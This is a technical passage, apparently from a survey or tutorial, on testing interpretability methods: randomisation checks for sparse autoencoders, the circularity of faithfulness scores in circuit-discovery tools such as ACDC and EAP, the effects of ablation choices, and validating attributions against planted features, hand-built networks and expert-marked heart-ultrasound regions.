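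Some earlier studies did find differences between trained and random models. Heap and colleagues cite a study of models trained on chess games, in which autoencoders found far more meaningful structure in trained models than in random ones. Another study found that auto-interpretability scores distinguished trained from random single-layer transformers. This fits Heap and colleagues' own results, in which the gap was wider for the smallest Pythia models than for the largest. They claim only that the average score can't show whether autoencoders find anything in trained models that they don't find in random ones.

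### Freezing parts of the autoencoder

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and randomised the tool. They compared ordinary autoencoders with three restricted ones:

- *Frozen decoder*: the directions are random and never change, but the encoder learns when to use each one.
- *Soft-frozen decoder*: each direction can move during training, but its cosine similarity to its random starting point must stay at 0.8 or above.
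- *Frozen encoder*: the pattern that activates each latent is random, while the activation threshold and the directions can change.

The restricted autoencoders did about as well as ordinary ones in the headline results, although ordinary ones should win easily if the usual scores measure how well an autoencoder has learned the model's concepts. The restricted versions scored 0.87 against 0.90 on interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on *probing* (predicting a concept, such as sentiment, from a single latent) and 0.73 against 0.72 on *causal editing*. Causal editing means swapping latents to change one fact, such as which country Paris is in, without changing others, such as which language people speak there.

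No single restricted version achieved all of these scores. The table covers one autoencoder design on the twelfth layer of Gemma-2-2B. Explained variance measures how well the autoencoder reproduces the activations, and 1 is perfect.

| Autoencoder | Explained variance | Probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
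| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The probing result comes from the frozen decoder and the editing result from the soft-frozen one. Taking the best of three baselines on each measure makes the baselines look somewhat stronger than any one of them is. Each baseline also still has a trained part. When the encoder was frozen, only about 30% of the latents scored above 0.7 on interpretability, so learning when a latent should be active seems to matter a lot.

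The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than its name suggests. The cosine limit of 0.8 lets a direction turn by up to 37 degrees, so its cosine with a real concept could rise to about 0.6, whereas two random directions in this model's activations typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that these directions have practically no chance of aligning fully with a given concept, but partial alignment may be enough for a good score. Much of the result remains under a stricter limit of 0.95, which allows a cosine of about 0.3. Editing fell only to 0.681 and probing to 0.637.

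The editing score has a baseline of 0.5, because it averages how often the target fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same. An edit that does nothing gets 0 on the first and 1 on the second. On Llama-3-8B, one frozen autoencoder explained none of the variance and was at chance on probing, yet it scored 0.485 on editing, against 0.527 for the ordinary version. We can't learn much about either autoencoder from scores this close together. On the Gemma layer in the table, the ordinary autoencoder is clearly above 0.5 and the soft-frozen decoder matches it, but the frozen decoder is only slightly above 0.5.

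Korznikov and colleagues also ran significance tests on two language models, with three random starting points for each autoencoder. Ordinary autoencoders did significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. So training usually helps, though often only a little. With only three runs each, a difference that isn't significant is weak evidence that two versions are equally good.

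One objection is that concepts may be spread over groups of latents, so tests of single latents miss what training achieves. Korznikov and colleagues tested this by probing with five latents. The ordinary autoencoders led the best frozen ones by 3.0% to 7.9%, which they consider a small advantage. They present their results as a criticism of the evaluation methods, not of autoencoders in general, and recommend that anyone proposing a new design report all three baselines alongside it.

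### Good reconstruction with the wrong directions

A second experiment by Korznikov and colleagues shows how an autoencoder can score well without finding the right directions. They generated artificial activations with 100 dimensions from 3,200 known directions, about 20 of which were active at a time. Some directions were active far more often than others, as seems to happen in real models. They trained four autoencoder designs with the correct number of latents and the correct average number of latents active at a time.

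All four designs explained about 71% of the variance. Three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions, nearly all among the most frequently active. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. When every direction was active equally often, TopK recovered 99.9%, while another design recovered only 3 of the 3,200 directions and still explained about 67% of the variance. TopK's advantage didn't carry over to the language models, where its frozen versions again came close to the ordinary version.

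With 32 directions for every dimension, many different sets of directions can add up to roughly the same activation, and training rewards an accurate sum whichever directions produce it. This may also be why the starting point matters so much. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same activations from Llama 3 8B and changed only the random seed. With 131,000 latents, only 30% were shared between runs.

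This complicates any test that randomises the language model and checks whether the latents change, because most of them would have changed anyway. The researcher first needs to measure how much two autoencoders differ on the same model, just as *GNN-VIEW* measured how much random models differ from each other.

### Necessary for some claims, sufficient for none

Whether an explanation has to pass a randomisation test depends on the claim. A heatmap meant to show what a network learned must change when the network's weights are randomised, unless the trained and random networks use the same evidence. A heatmap meant only to show what the architecture responds to doesn't have to change, as Adebayo and colleagues acknowledge. Similarly, a description can predict when a latent is active even in a random transformer, but the claim that the latent represents a learned concept requires some measure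 on which the trained model does better than the random one.

Passing a randomisation test never establishes that an explanation is correct. If a heatmap passes, it will also pass with its ranking reversed, so that the least important pixel comes first. The reversed heatmap depends on the weights exactly as much as the original, and the rank correlation between the heatmaps before and after randomisation is the same. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes the two tests as necessary but not sufficient. An ablation test can distinguish the original heatmap from the reversed one, because removing the pixels that the reversed one ranks first should do little damage.

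Passing the model randomisation test does not remove the circularity in an ablation test. Occlusion passes because its heatmaps change with the weights, but it still wins the first step of a deletion curve on a random network. To detect this, researchers have to repeat the whole procedure on the random network, including the ablation test, rather than only compare heatmaps. If a method beats a random ranking by as much on the random network as on the trained one, relative to the range of each network's outputs, its win on the trained network is no evidence that it found anything the network learned.

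## Test circuits by a criterion the search did not use

Occlusion has an advantage at the first step of a deletion curve, and programs that search for circuits can have the same advantage at every step. These programs remove connections from a model while checking that its output hardly changes, and researchers then judge the finished circuit by how little its output differs from the full model's.

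### A search that keeps its own test score low

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, introduced the best-known of these programs, ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery). It compares outputs by their *KL divergence*:

D = Σ p · ln(p / q)

Here p is the full model's probability for a possible next token, q is the circuit's probability for the same token, and the sum runs over all tokens. D is zero if the two outputs are identical and positive otherwise. The search has four steps:

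1. Start with the whole model as the circuit, so that D = 0.
2. Take a connection that leads into the output, and replace its signal with the signal from a contrasting prompt.
3. Measure D again, averaged over the prompts. If it rose by less than a threshold τ, leave the connection out for good. Otherwise, put it back.
4. Do the same for every other connection, working back towards the input.

This rule limits the final divergence. Write D_k for the divergence after k removals. Each removal satisfies D_k − D_(k−1) < τ, and D_0 is zero, so adding up all R removals gives

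D_R < R · τ

The limit holds for any network, including one with random weights, as long as the test uses the same prompts, replacement values and metric as the search.

The table shows how loose the limit is for two circuits that Conmy and colleagues found for the docstring task, in a model with 1,377 connections:

| Threshold τ | Connections kept | Limit on divergence | Measured divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
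| 0.005 | 258 | 5.6 | 0.33 |
| 0.095 | 34 | 127.6 | 1.2 |

The limit alone therefore explains little of these scores, and the step-by-step selection probably matters more. ACDC removes a connection whenever doing so lowers the divergence, so it tends to select sets of removals whose errors happen to cancel out under the search conditions.

The number of surviving connections is more informative, because the rule doesn't fix it. ACDC could have kept all 1,377. A circuit that researchers had earlier found by hand has 37 connections and a divergence of 1.1, so at this size the automated search did about as well as people.

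Conmy and colleagues also ran ACDC and two other search methods on a model with scrambled weights. On the task of continuing a repeated sequence, they measured the divergence on held-out prompts. All three methods reached a significantly lower divergence on the trained model, so the scores partly reflected what it had learned. But when the replacement value was zero, the other two methods could also lower the divergence on the scrambled model, which suggests that they are more prone than ACDC to finding circuits that don't exist.

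ACDC can miss parts that the model uses, and missing them may not affect its score. In the earlier model f = max(x1, x2) + 0.5·x3, every feature is 1 and the replacement value is zero. Suppose the search keeps a feature only if removing it changes the output by at least 0.2. Removing x1 changes nothing, so the search drops it and then keeps x2 and x3. This pair gives the full output but fails a necessity test, which the search never runs. If the search had started with x2, it would have kept x1 instead.

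The choice of metric can also distort the result. When Conmy and colleagues searched for circuits with a large logit difference on the names task, some circuits reached more than 15, compared with 4.11 for the full model. These searches also missed the heads that normally lower the right name's score, because removing them increases the logit difference. KL divergence penalises a circuit for differing from the model in either direction, which is one reason the researchers preferred it.

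### Attribution patching estimates the same effect

ACDC runs the model once for every connection it tries to remove. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) replaces these runs with edge attribution patching (EAP), which multiplies the change in each connection's signal by the slope of the metric. EAP scores every connection with two forward passes and one backward pass. This first-order estimate assumes that the slope stays the same between the normal signal and the contrasting one. If the metric is x² and x goes from 3 to 0, the slope at the start is 6 and the estimated change is −18, while the real change is −9.

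On the docstring task, the estimates explained only 27% of the variance in the measured effects and, judging by the line of best fit, were about twice as large as they should have been. Syed and colleagues still found that EAP's circuits matched those found by hand more closely than ACDC's did on two of three tasks.

A faithfulness test of an EAP circuit is less circular than the same test of an ACDC circuit. EAP estimates the effect of each connection in an otherwise intact model, then cuts all the low-ranked ones together, so no limit like R·τ applies. EAP also can't use KL divergence as its metric, because the intact model's divergence from itself is zero, the lowest possible value, and every slope at that minimum is zero. Testing the circuit by KL divergence therefore changes the metric, though usually not the replacement value.

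The way researchers choose a circuit's size can make validation circular again. *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) describes the usual practice, which is to find the smallest set of top-ranked connections that reaches a target faithfulness, typically at least 80%, on held-out prompts. A faithfulness of 80% then reflects the rule for stopping the search, so the held-out prompts are no longer an independent test.

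### How the names circuit can score above 100% or below zero

Faithfulness scores also depend on how the researcher carries out the ablation. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices:

- the level of detail, such as attention heads or single neurons;
- whether to replace a component's whole output, the signal on one connection, or the signal along a whole path;
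- the replacement value;
- whether to ablate at every token or only at certain positions;
- whether to put contrasting signals into a normal run, or normal signals into a contrasting run;
- whether to ablate the circuit or its complement.

They compared seven earlier studies, and no two had made the same six choices.

Miller and colleagues then retested the names circuit. Wang and colleagues had got their score of 87% by replacing the outputs of the other heads with means, taking token positions into account. Scores were substantially higher when connections were cut instead of whole heads. They were lower when values from other prompts were used instead of means, and when ablation was applied at every position. Across combinations of these choices, scores ranged from below zero to above 100%. Wang and colleagues had described their circuit as a set of connections at particular positions,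 but the test that best fits this description gave a median score well above 100%.

A circuit's score can depend even on whether one averages over prompts before or after dividing by the full model's result. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 4.0 on one prompt and 0.5 on another, and the circuit's is 3.0 and 1.0. Averaging first gives 2.0/2.25, or 89%. Dividing first gives 75% and 200%, which average 138%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, and Miller and colleagues got substantially higher scores by dividing first.

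The scores for single prompts varied widely, with a few in the tens of thousands of percent. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) argue in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* that such extremes are mostly harmless. They tend to occur on prompts where the full model gives both answers nearly the same probability, so the calculation divides by a number close to zero. Without the division, the gap between circuit and model tended to be smaller on those prompts. This explains the outliers but not why a different kind of ablation moves the median.

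Another circuit shows how much the replacement value can matter. Researchers had studied how a Pythia model with 2.8 billion weights recalls whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. When Miller and colleagues replaced everything with means, the model was right about a third of the time, no better than guessing. When they used values from a prompt about an athlete in another sport, both the fully replaced model and the circuit scored 0%, presumably because the new values pointed to the wrong sport. With means, the circuit did much better. The 0% shows that the circuit can't produce the right answer when the rest of the model carries evidence for a wrong one. It doesn't refute the original researchers' claim, because they had only wanted to find where the model recalls the fact.

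### Two correct circuits for one compiled model

Miller and colleagues used the Tracr model that calculates the proportion of x's to show why changing the ablation can change which circuit is correct. One connection from the input to an attention head carries only the position of each symbol. The positions are the same in every input, so replacing this signal with its value from another input changes nothing, and the circuit doesn't need the connection. Replacing the signal with zeros erases the positions, so the circuit then does need the connection.

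Conmy and colleagues had included this connection in their answer key, the list of connections that a perfect search should find. They scored each search by the area under a curve that compares correct finds with false alarms, where 1 is perfect and random guessing gives 0.5. The combinations for ACDC on this model were:

| Replacement in the search | Replacement that fits the answer key | Score |
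|---|---|---|
| Value from another input | Zero | 0.679 |
| Zero | Zero | 1.000 |
| Value from another input | Value from another input | Perfect |

The last row comes from Miller and colleagues, who removed the connection from the key. All three search methods then recovered the circuit perfectly. ACDC's search had therefore worked in this model, and its mediocre score came from a mismatch with the key.

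Both circuits are valid, but they differ on whether the task includes working out the positions. Miller and colleagues make the same point about the names task. Zero ablation suits a circuit that should include whatever makes the model produce a name, and mean ablation suits one that should leave that out.

Testing a circuit with the same replacement value the search used makes it more likely to pass, whether or not the circuit is correct. But a new replacement value can make a correct circuit fail if it removes something the circuit is meant to depend on. A researcher therefore needs to decide in advance which conditions the circuit may depend on, then choose a new replacement value that preserves them.

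### When the score prefers the worse circuit

Researchers often use faithfulness to choose between candidate circuits. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* tests how well this works by comparing pairs of circuits of equal size. Each circuit gets two scores:

- F, its faithfulness, based on the KL divergence from the full model on 100 validation prompts;
- Q, which is usually the share of 100 other prompts on which the circuit gives the same answer as the full model. For the greater-than task, it is the share of valid answers.

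The paper calls a pair of circuits *misranked* if the one with the higher Q has the lower F. Q always uses replacement values from other prompts, while F uses either those values, mean values or zeros.

Some of the pairs were edited versions of published circuits, with between one component and three quarters of them swapped for others. The rest came from four search methods, each run from 30 random starting points on the names, greater-than, docstring and acronym tasks. Besides ACDC and EAP, these were EAP-IG, which averages the slopes over several steps between the two inputs, and Edge-SP, which learns by gradient descent which connections to keep. The table gives the share of pairs that F misranked and, in brackets, the average loss in Q from choosing the wrong circuit:

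| Pairs | F uses values from other prompts | F uses zeros |
|---|---|---|
| Edited greater-than circuits | 4.4% (1.2 points) | 53.4% (25.5 points) |
| Found by EAP | 15.9% (1.8 points) | 44.1% (4.1 points) |
| Found by EAP-IG | 24.4% (1.1 points) | 37.6% (1.4 points) |
| Found by ACDC | 20.6% (0.9 points) | 39.9% (1.4 points) |
| Found by Edge-SP | 13.2% (2.0 points) | 42.9% (11.8 points) |

Chance could account for some of the errors in the middle column. On a task with one answer per prompt, Q is computed from 300 answers, because the paper runs every prompt with three sets of replacement values. A loss of one or two points is therefore a difference of only three to six answers.

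F and Q also measure different things. Suppose the full model gives two options probabilities of 0.90 and 0.10, and the circuit gives them 0.55 and 0.45. The answer is the same, but the KL divergence is 0.29. If the full model instead gives 0.52 and 0.48, and the circuit reverses them, the answer changes but the divergence is only 0.003. A circuit can therefore match more answers and still have a worse F.

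The jump to 53.4% is too large for such explanations, and choosing a greater-than circuit at random would have worked about as well. But Q is itself an ablation score, and it uses the same replacement values as F in the middle column but not in the last, which gives the middle column an advantage. If Q had used zeros, F with zeros would probably have looked better. The result shows that the two kinds of ablation often rank circuits differently, but it can't show which ranking is right.

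Q has some independent support. It fell from 99% to 48% on the names task as the researchers swapped out more of the published circuit, as it should if that circuit is roughly right. But on the docstring task, the published circuit matched only 34% of the model's answers, and several search methods found circuits that did better.

*Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* attributes misranking to the replaced signals, which change the conditions under which the circuit operates. To test this, the researchers selected 100 pairs that F had misranked on both sets of prompts. For each pair, they restored the full model's original signals on some of the connections outside the circuits, trying up to 50 random selections. In 96 pairs, at least one selection made F rank the better circuit higher on both sets of prompts. In 60 of those pairs, restoring about 5% of the available groups of connections was enough.

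The replaced signals clearly can affect the ranking, but 96 out of 100 overstates the strength of the evidence. If each random selection had only a 10% chance of reversing a close ranking, at least one of 50 independent tries would succeed 99.5% of the time. The paper also acknowledges that the original signals can carry information the circuit couldn't compute by itself. Running the same search on correctly ranked pairs would show how easily restored signals reverse any ranking.

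Changing the metric helps only partly. The researchers also scored the discovered circuits by logit difference and by the difference in probability between right and wrong answers. In 1,354 of 15,948 comparisons on the four language-model tasks, the circuit with the lower Q scored better on all three metrics. The loss was at least five points in only 144 of these cases, so agreement between metrics guards reasonably well against large errors, but not against small ones.

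### Many circuits with perfect scores

A perfect score also doesn't single out one circuit. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR. It was small enough for them to test every possible circuit by removing the rest of the network, and 85 circuits gave the right answer every time. They then looked for ways to read each circuit's neurons as a series of logic gates and found an average of 535.8 valid readings per circuit.

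When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations they found this way grew from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. Choosing the smallest circuit still left more than one explanation.

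These counts may exaggerate the problem, because they treat two circuits as separate even when the only difference is a connection that has no effect on the answer. The networks were also all tiny compared with a language model. Méloux and colleagues accept that larger models may behave differently, but argue that anyone who believes they do needs to show why.

A second criterion can rule out some candidate circuits. In the model f = max(x1, x2) + 0.5·x3, three sets of features give the full output when the rest are zero: x1 with x3, x2 with x3, and all three together. A necessity test rules out both pairs.

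### New samples and new wordings

If many circuits can perform a task, a search may return a different one each time. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, studied this in GPT-2 small and two Llama models with about a billion weights. They repeated the search on 100 random resamples of the same prompts, then varied the wording, the replacement values and the search settings. The circuits changed substantially under nearly all of these variations. One cause is that a connection's effect varies a lot from prompt to prompt, even when researchers measure it exactly. Its average effect therefore depends on the sample, and a small change in that average can move the connection into or out of the circuit.

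The usual measure of agreement is the *Jaccard index*, the number of connections in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. Two circuits of 100 connections each that share 80 have an index of 80/120, or 0.67. Méloux and colleagues recommend resampling the prompts routinely and reporting how stable the circuit is.

Better scoring can make circuits vary less between samples. Wu and colleagues' method weights each step between the two inputs by how much the connection's signal changes during that step, whereas EAP-IG weights all steps equally. Across repeated samples of 1,000 prompts, their method's circuits overlapped with one another at least as much as EAP-IG's did, and often more.

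Better scoring didn't remove the variation between wordings. Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts that test whether GPT-2 small matches a verb to a singular or plural noun. The prompts fell into two groups according to their sentence template, and circuits overlapped a good deal within each group but hardly at all between them. This suggests that the model handles the task differently depending on the wording. However, low overlap alone doesn't prove this, since Bayat Makou and colleagues found circuits with different connections that did the same job.

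Testing each circuit on the other wording is more direct. Rai and colleagues wrote variants of four tasks that differed in wording, difficulty or subject matter. They found a circuit for each variant, then tested it on a related variant and compared it with that variant's own circuit. A circuit failed to transfer if it did worse than the variant's own circuit by more than random variation in the prompts could explain. Of 136 pairs of variants across three models, both circuits transferred in 43, only one did in 86, and neither did in 7.

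Some of the failures were large. One task lists which object is in which box and then asks what a particular box contains. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit found on questions about the first object in the list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth. Testing on new prompts about the first object wouldn't have revealed the drop. But on the task of completing a repeated sequence, the circuits transferred in both directions in all nine pairs.

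Testing on a mixture of wordings isn't enough if the search used the same mixture. Rai and colleagues searched for a single circuit in Llama-3.1-8B on a half-and-half mixture of addition problems and the box task:

| Prompts used in the search | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on the box task |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Box task only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Both | 0.92 | 0.70 |

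The mixed circuit did well on both tasks, although the first two rows suggest that the model handles them differently. Of its connections, 15% appeared only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the box circuit and 28% in both. A researcher who treated the mixture as one task might take the high scores as evidence of a single mechanism.

Rai and colleagues propose grouping the prompts by their attribution scores before searching, so that each group gets its own circuit. The grouping separated different tasks cleanly. Within a task, it worked best for the seven pairs in which neither circuit had transferred. For the other pairs, the results weren't consistently clearer than those from random groups.

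### Search with one criterion and test with others

These results suggest a procedure for finding a circuit and then testing it on criteria that the search didn't use:

1. Write down what the circuit should explain and what it may take for granted, such as the positions of words. Choose all the tests now, including the replacement values that suit this claim.
2. Search with one metric and one replacement value. Repeat the search on several samples of prompts, keep the circuits the same size, and report how much they overlap.
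3. Stop changing the circuits. Test them on new prompts with the search's own settings, to see how much of the original score was luck.
4. Change one thing at a time: the metric, then the replacement value. Then run a necessity test by ablating the circuit instead of its complement.
5. Test the circuits on wordings that the search didn't include. For each new wording, also run a search on it and use the resulting circuit for comparison.

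Suppose a researcher searches by KL divergence, with replacement values from other prompts, and finds two circuits of 200 connections each:

| Test | Circuit A | Circuit B |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence on the search prompts (lower is better) | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| KL divergence on new prompts (lower is better) | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| Answers that match the full model, same replacement (higher is better) | 91% | 92% |
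| Answers that match the full model, using means (higher is better) | 71% | 90% |
| Logit difference left after ablating the circuit (lower is better) | 40% | 12% |
| Answers that match the full model, new wording and means (higher is better) | 48% | 87% |

Circuit A scores better than circuit B on the search's own criterion, even on new prompts. But it loses about 20 points when means replace the values from other prompts, so it probably depends on something in those values. The necessity test suggests that it also leaves out parts of the model that can do the same job. Circuit B is the better explanation, although a researcher who looked only at KL divergence would have chosen A.

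The comparison circuit from step 5 helps to interpret B's failure on new wording. If a circuit found on the new wording does well there and B doesn't, the model probably relies on connections that B lacks, and the researcher should limit the claim to the original wording. If neither circuit does well, the search or the ablation may not work for that wording, and the result is weak evidence about B.

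All these tests replace signals, so they can share errors. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, three metrics sometimes agreed on the worse circuit. Every replacement may also remove a signal that the circuit needs from outside it. If a researcher uses these tests to revise the circuit, they become part of the search, and the researcher needs a new criterion to test the result.

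## Use a reference the method did not supply

Changing the metric or the replacement value makes a test harder to pass, but the test still removes the parts that the method chose. A check is more independent when the parts that should matter are identified without the method. Researchers have planted features in the training data, built networks whose computation they know, and ablated regions that an expert marked. They have also asked whether knowing where a component is helps them edit or compress a model.

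### Planting a feature that the model has to use

Suppose every X-ray that shows cancer also has a watermark. A network trained on these images may use the watermark, but it may also diagnose cancer from the tissue, so nobody knows what a correct heatmap should show. Zhou and colleagues remove this doubt by making the original evidence useless. They keep each image's label with probability r and flip it otherwise, then add the planted feature according to the *new* label. With two classes, a model that ignores the planted feature has an expected accuracy of at most

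max(r, 1 − r)

At r = 0.5 this is 50%, so a model that reaches 95% on a reasonably large test set must be using the planted feature.

They applied this to photographs of similar-looking bird species. In one of the two classes, they added a watermark or noise, blurred part of the image, or changed its brightness or hue. They trained 100 networks and, for the 70 that exceeded 95% accuracy, measured what share of each heatmap's total score fell inside the region that the planted change could affect. The share should have been close to 100%, but none of the five attribution methods consistently came near that. SHAP did best, with an average of 69%. The regions covered 40% of the image on average, so a uniform heatmap would have scored 40%.

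The reference region has to include every place where a planted change could appear in an image of any class. If positive images have a watermark at the top and negative ones have it at the bottom, a network can classify an image as negative because the top is empty. A heatmap that marks the empty strip is then correct. In the bird experiments, the methods were often better at marking watermarks that were present than places where one was missing. LIME, for example, can measure how the output changes when it hides a watermark, but it can't create a missing one by hiding pixels.

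Zhou and colleagues also gave random labels to beer reviews. They changed every "a", "an" and "the" to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in those labeled negative. A network with an attention layer reached over 97% accuracy, which was possible only by using these articles. The articles made up 7.9% of the text and received 8.6% of the attention, so anyone who read the attention weights as an explanation would have missed that the network relied on them.

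A network may not use everything that the researcher planted. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network on images with informative objects both in the centre and at the edge. The network reached 100% accuracy but used only the objects at the edge. High accuracy therefore shows only that a network uses something in the planted region, so a heatmap that marks only one corner of a watermark may be right. The score that Zhou and colleagues used on the birds allows for this, because it penalises only what a heatmap marks outside the region.

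Marks outside the region aren't always mistakes either. To judge whether someone has brightened part of a photograph, a network may compare that part with the surrounding pixels. Those pixels carry no information about the label by themselves, but they help the network detect the planted change, much as the uninformative features in Hooker and colleagues' toy data helped a linear model subtract noise. A score somewhat below 100% is therefore weak evidence against a method, at least for changes in brightness or hue.

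Planted features may also be easier to find than natural ones. When Zhou and colleagues varied how visible the changes were, SHAP did better on more visible watermarks, while the other combinations of method and change showed no consistent trend. People most need attribution methods to find evidence they haven't noticed, and success on a large watermark may not carry over to those cases, though failure is more informative. Zhou and colleagues recommend a "dry run", in which developers train a model that must use a known feature and check that their chosen method finds it before applying the method to the real model.

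### Building the network so that the answer is known

Researchers can also rule out some explanations by cutting connections in the network. In the DiFull test from *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, Rao, Böhle and Schiele arrange four photographs in a 2-by-2 grid, pass each one through the network's convolutional layers separately, and give each its own classifier. The score for the top-left photograph can't depend on the other three, so any importance its heatmap gives them is wrong. In an ordinary grid test, the whole grid goes through the network together, so if two photographs show similar dogs, one dog may affect the score for the other, and a heatmap that marks both may be correct.

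Rao and colleagues put the same class in the top-left and bottom-right cells and computed 2,000 heatmaps per method. Grad-CAM marked both cells, although only one could affect the output. The reason is that Grad-CAM averages the slopes over all positions in a layer before multiplying them by the activations. Suppose a feature detector is active in both cells that show the class, with activations of 5, 0, 0 and 5, and the slopes are 1, 0, 0 and 0 because only the top-left cell connects to the output:

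| Score | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slope times activation | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average slope (0.25) times activation, as in Grad-CAM | 1.25 | 0 | 0 | 1.25 |

Half of Grad-CAM's score lands on a photograph that the output doesn't depend on.

Methods based on plain slopes were nearly perfect on DiFull, and occlusion also did well. The design almost guarantees this, because the slope for a disconnected pixel is exactly zero and hiding it changes nothing. On the ordinary grid, the slope-based methods spread their scores almost evenly over the four photographs. A pass on DiFull is therefore weak evidence for these methods, though a failure such as Grad-CAM's reveals a real error. DiFull also can't show which pixels matter *within* the right photograph, as Rao and colleagues acknowledge.

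Zhang and colleagues go further and set every weight by hand. Their main network has 17 layers and about 675,000 weights, and it names the most common of several foreground colours in an image. It does this by detecting each colour and counting the pixels. The detector for the colour (R, G, B) computes

C(r, g, b) = max(0, I_R(r) + I_G(g) + I_B(b) − 2)

where I_R(r) is 1 if a pixel's red value r equals R and 0 otherwise, and the other two terms do the same for green and blue. C is therefore 1 only when all three values match. Pixels of the target colour count for the answer, pixels of the other foreground colours count against it, and the background has no effect.

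On this network, the results of some methods depended heavily on the replacement value. Integrated gradients and occlusion passed the test for finding the relevant pixels when they used the true background colour, a very dark grey (20, 20, 20). They failed when they used black (0, 0, 0), although the two colours look almost the same. DeepSHAP found the relevant pixels but often confused evidence for the answer with evidence against it.

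Because Zhang and colleagues know the right answer, they can also grade the ablation tests themselves. They ranked the attribution methods by how well they matched the truth, ranked them again with three ablation tests, and computed the rank correlation between the two. They used one network that ignores unfamiliar colours and another that responds to them unpredictably, as a trained network might:

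| Ablation test | Network ignores unfamiliar colours | Network responds unpredictably |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| Deletion | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Sensitivity-N | 0.81 | 0.65 |

Sensitivity-N removes random sets of pixels and checks whether the change in output matches the sum of their scores. All three tests became less accurate when the replaced pixels could confuse the network, and the insertion test's ranking became almost unrelated to the reference ranking. This is direct evidence that a poor replacement value can make an ablation test rank methods wrongly. Some of the disagreement may also come from the reference ranking, which counts only evidence for an answer, while the ablation tests are also affected by evidence against it.

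A network that counts colours is far simpler than one that recognises birds, and Zhang and colleagues didn't test transformers. They present their test as a way to find failures, since a method that works on one hand-built network may still fail on others. The compiled Tracr models used in circuit research have the same limitation.

### Ablating a region that an expert marked

For a model trained on real data, an expert can mark the part of the input that should matter. Researchers often measure how much a heatmap overlaps with this region, but the model may rely on something else, as with Petsiuk and colleagues' photograph of a car on a road. Han and Kim ablated the region to test directly whether the model relied on it.

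Han and Kim studied two models, a transformer and a convolutional network, that estimate the *ejection fraction* from ultrasound videos of the heart. The ejection fraction is the share of blood that the left ventricle pumps out with each beat. Experts had traced the ventricle in two frames of each video, when it was full and when it had contracted. Han and Kim divided each frame into a 7-by-7 grid and measured the fraction of heatmap-marked cells that fell inside the ventricle.

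Evaluators usually compare this overlap with the share of the frame that the ventricle covers, but a random heatmap can score above that share. Han and Kim counted a cell as part of the ventricle if the tracing covered more than 20% of it, so a tracing that covers a tenth of the frame might include 8 of the 49 cells, or 16%. Heatmaps also have patterns from the network's design rather than from the image. To account for such effects, Han and Kim scored random heatmaps with the same procedure. They averaged 0.164 for adults and 0.124 for children, whose ventricles take up fewer cells.

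They then replaced the ventricle in all 32 frames with pixels sampled from elsewhere in the scan, which kept a similar mix of brightness but destroyed the shape. As a control, they did the same to an equal number of cells that neither the expert nor the heatmap had marked. The model's dependence on the ventricle is

u = |change after replacing the ventricle| − |change after replacing the control|

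If the estimate moves by 12 points in the first case and 2 in the second, u is 10 points and the ratio is 6. The results were:

| Measure | Transformer, adults | Convolutional network, adults | Convolutional network, children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap with the ventricle, as a multiple of chance | 3.55 | 4.20 | 4.71 |
| Effect of replacing the ventricle, as a multiple of the control | 2.0 | 6.0 | 3.4 |
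| Scans in which neither the ventricle nor the heatmap's region mattered | 62% | 13% | 17% |
| How well overlap predicts dependence (AUC) | 0.515 | 0.666 | 0.696 |

On adults, the two models differ by 18% in overlap but by a factor of three in the ablation. The convolutional network also had more overlap on children than on adults but depended less on the ventricle in children, so ranking the two groups by overlap gives the wrong order.

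The last row shows how well overlap identifies the scans in which a model depends most on the ventricle. The AUC is the probability that a scan with high dependence has more overlap than a scan with low dependence, so 0.5 is chance. For the transformer, overlap was useless for this. Even in the scans where neither region mattered, its overlap averaged 3.39 times chance. One possible reason is that the ventricle appears in much the same place in every scan, so a heatmap that always marks that place will overlap with the ventricle whatever the model uses. Heatmaps from other patients' scans would control for this, but random heatmaps don't.

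Han and Kim used Grad-CAM for the convolutional network and a method based on attention and gradients for the transformer, so the difference in overlap between the models may partly reflect the methods. They also recommend reporting the AUC because it varied only one-eighth as much as overlap across three training runs of the transformer. But the AUC was close to 0.5, which is chance level, in every run, and a measure that stays at chance will look stable.

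Overlap can be low even when the heatmap is correct, because the expert may have marked the ventricle when the model uses something outside it. To check for this, Han and Kim also replaced the cells that the heatmap ranked highest outside the ventricle, and compared the effect with the same control. The transformer used this region but not the ventricle in only 20 of 600 scans (3.3%), and the convolutional network did so in only 60 of 1,255 (4.8%).

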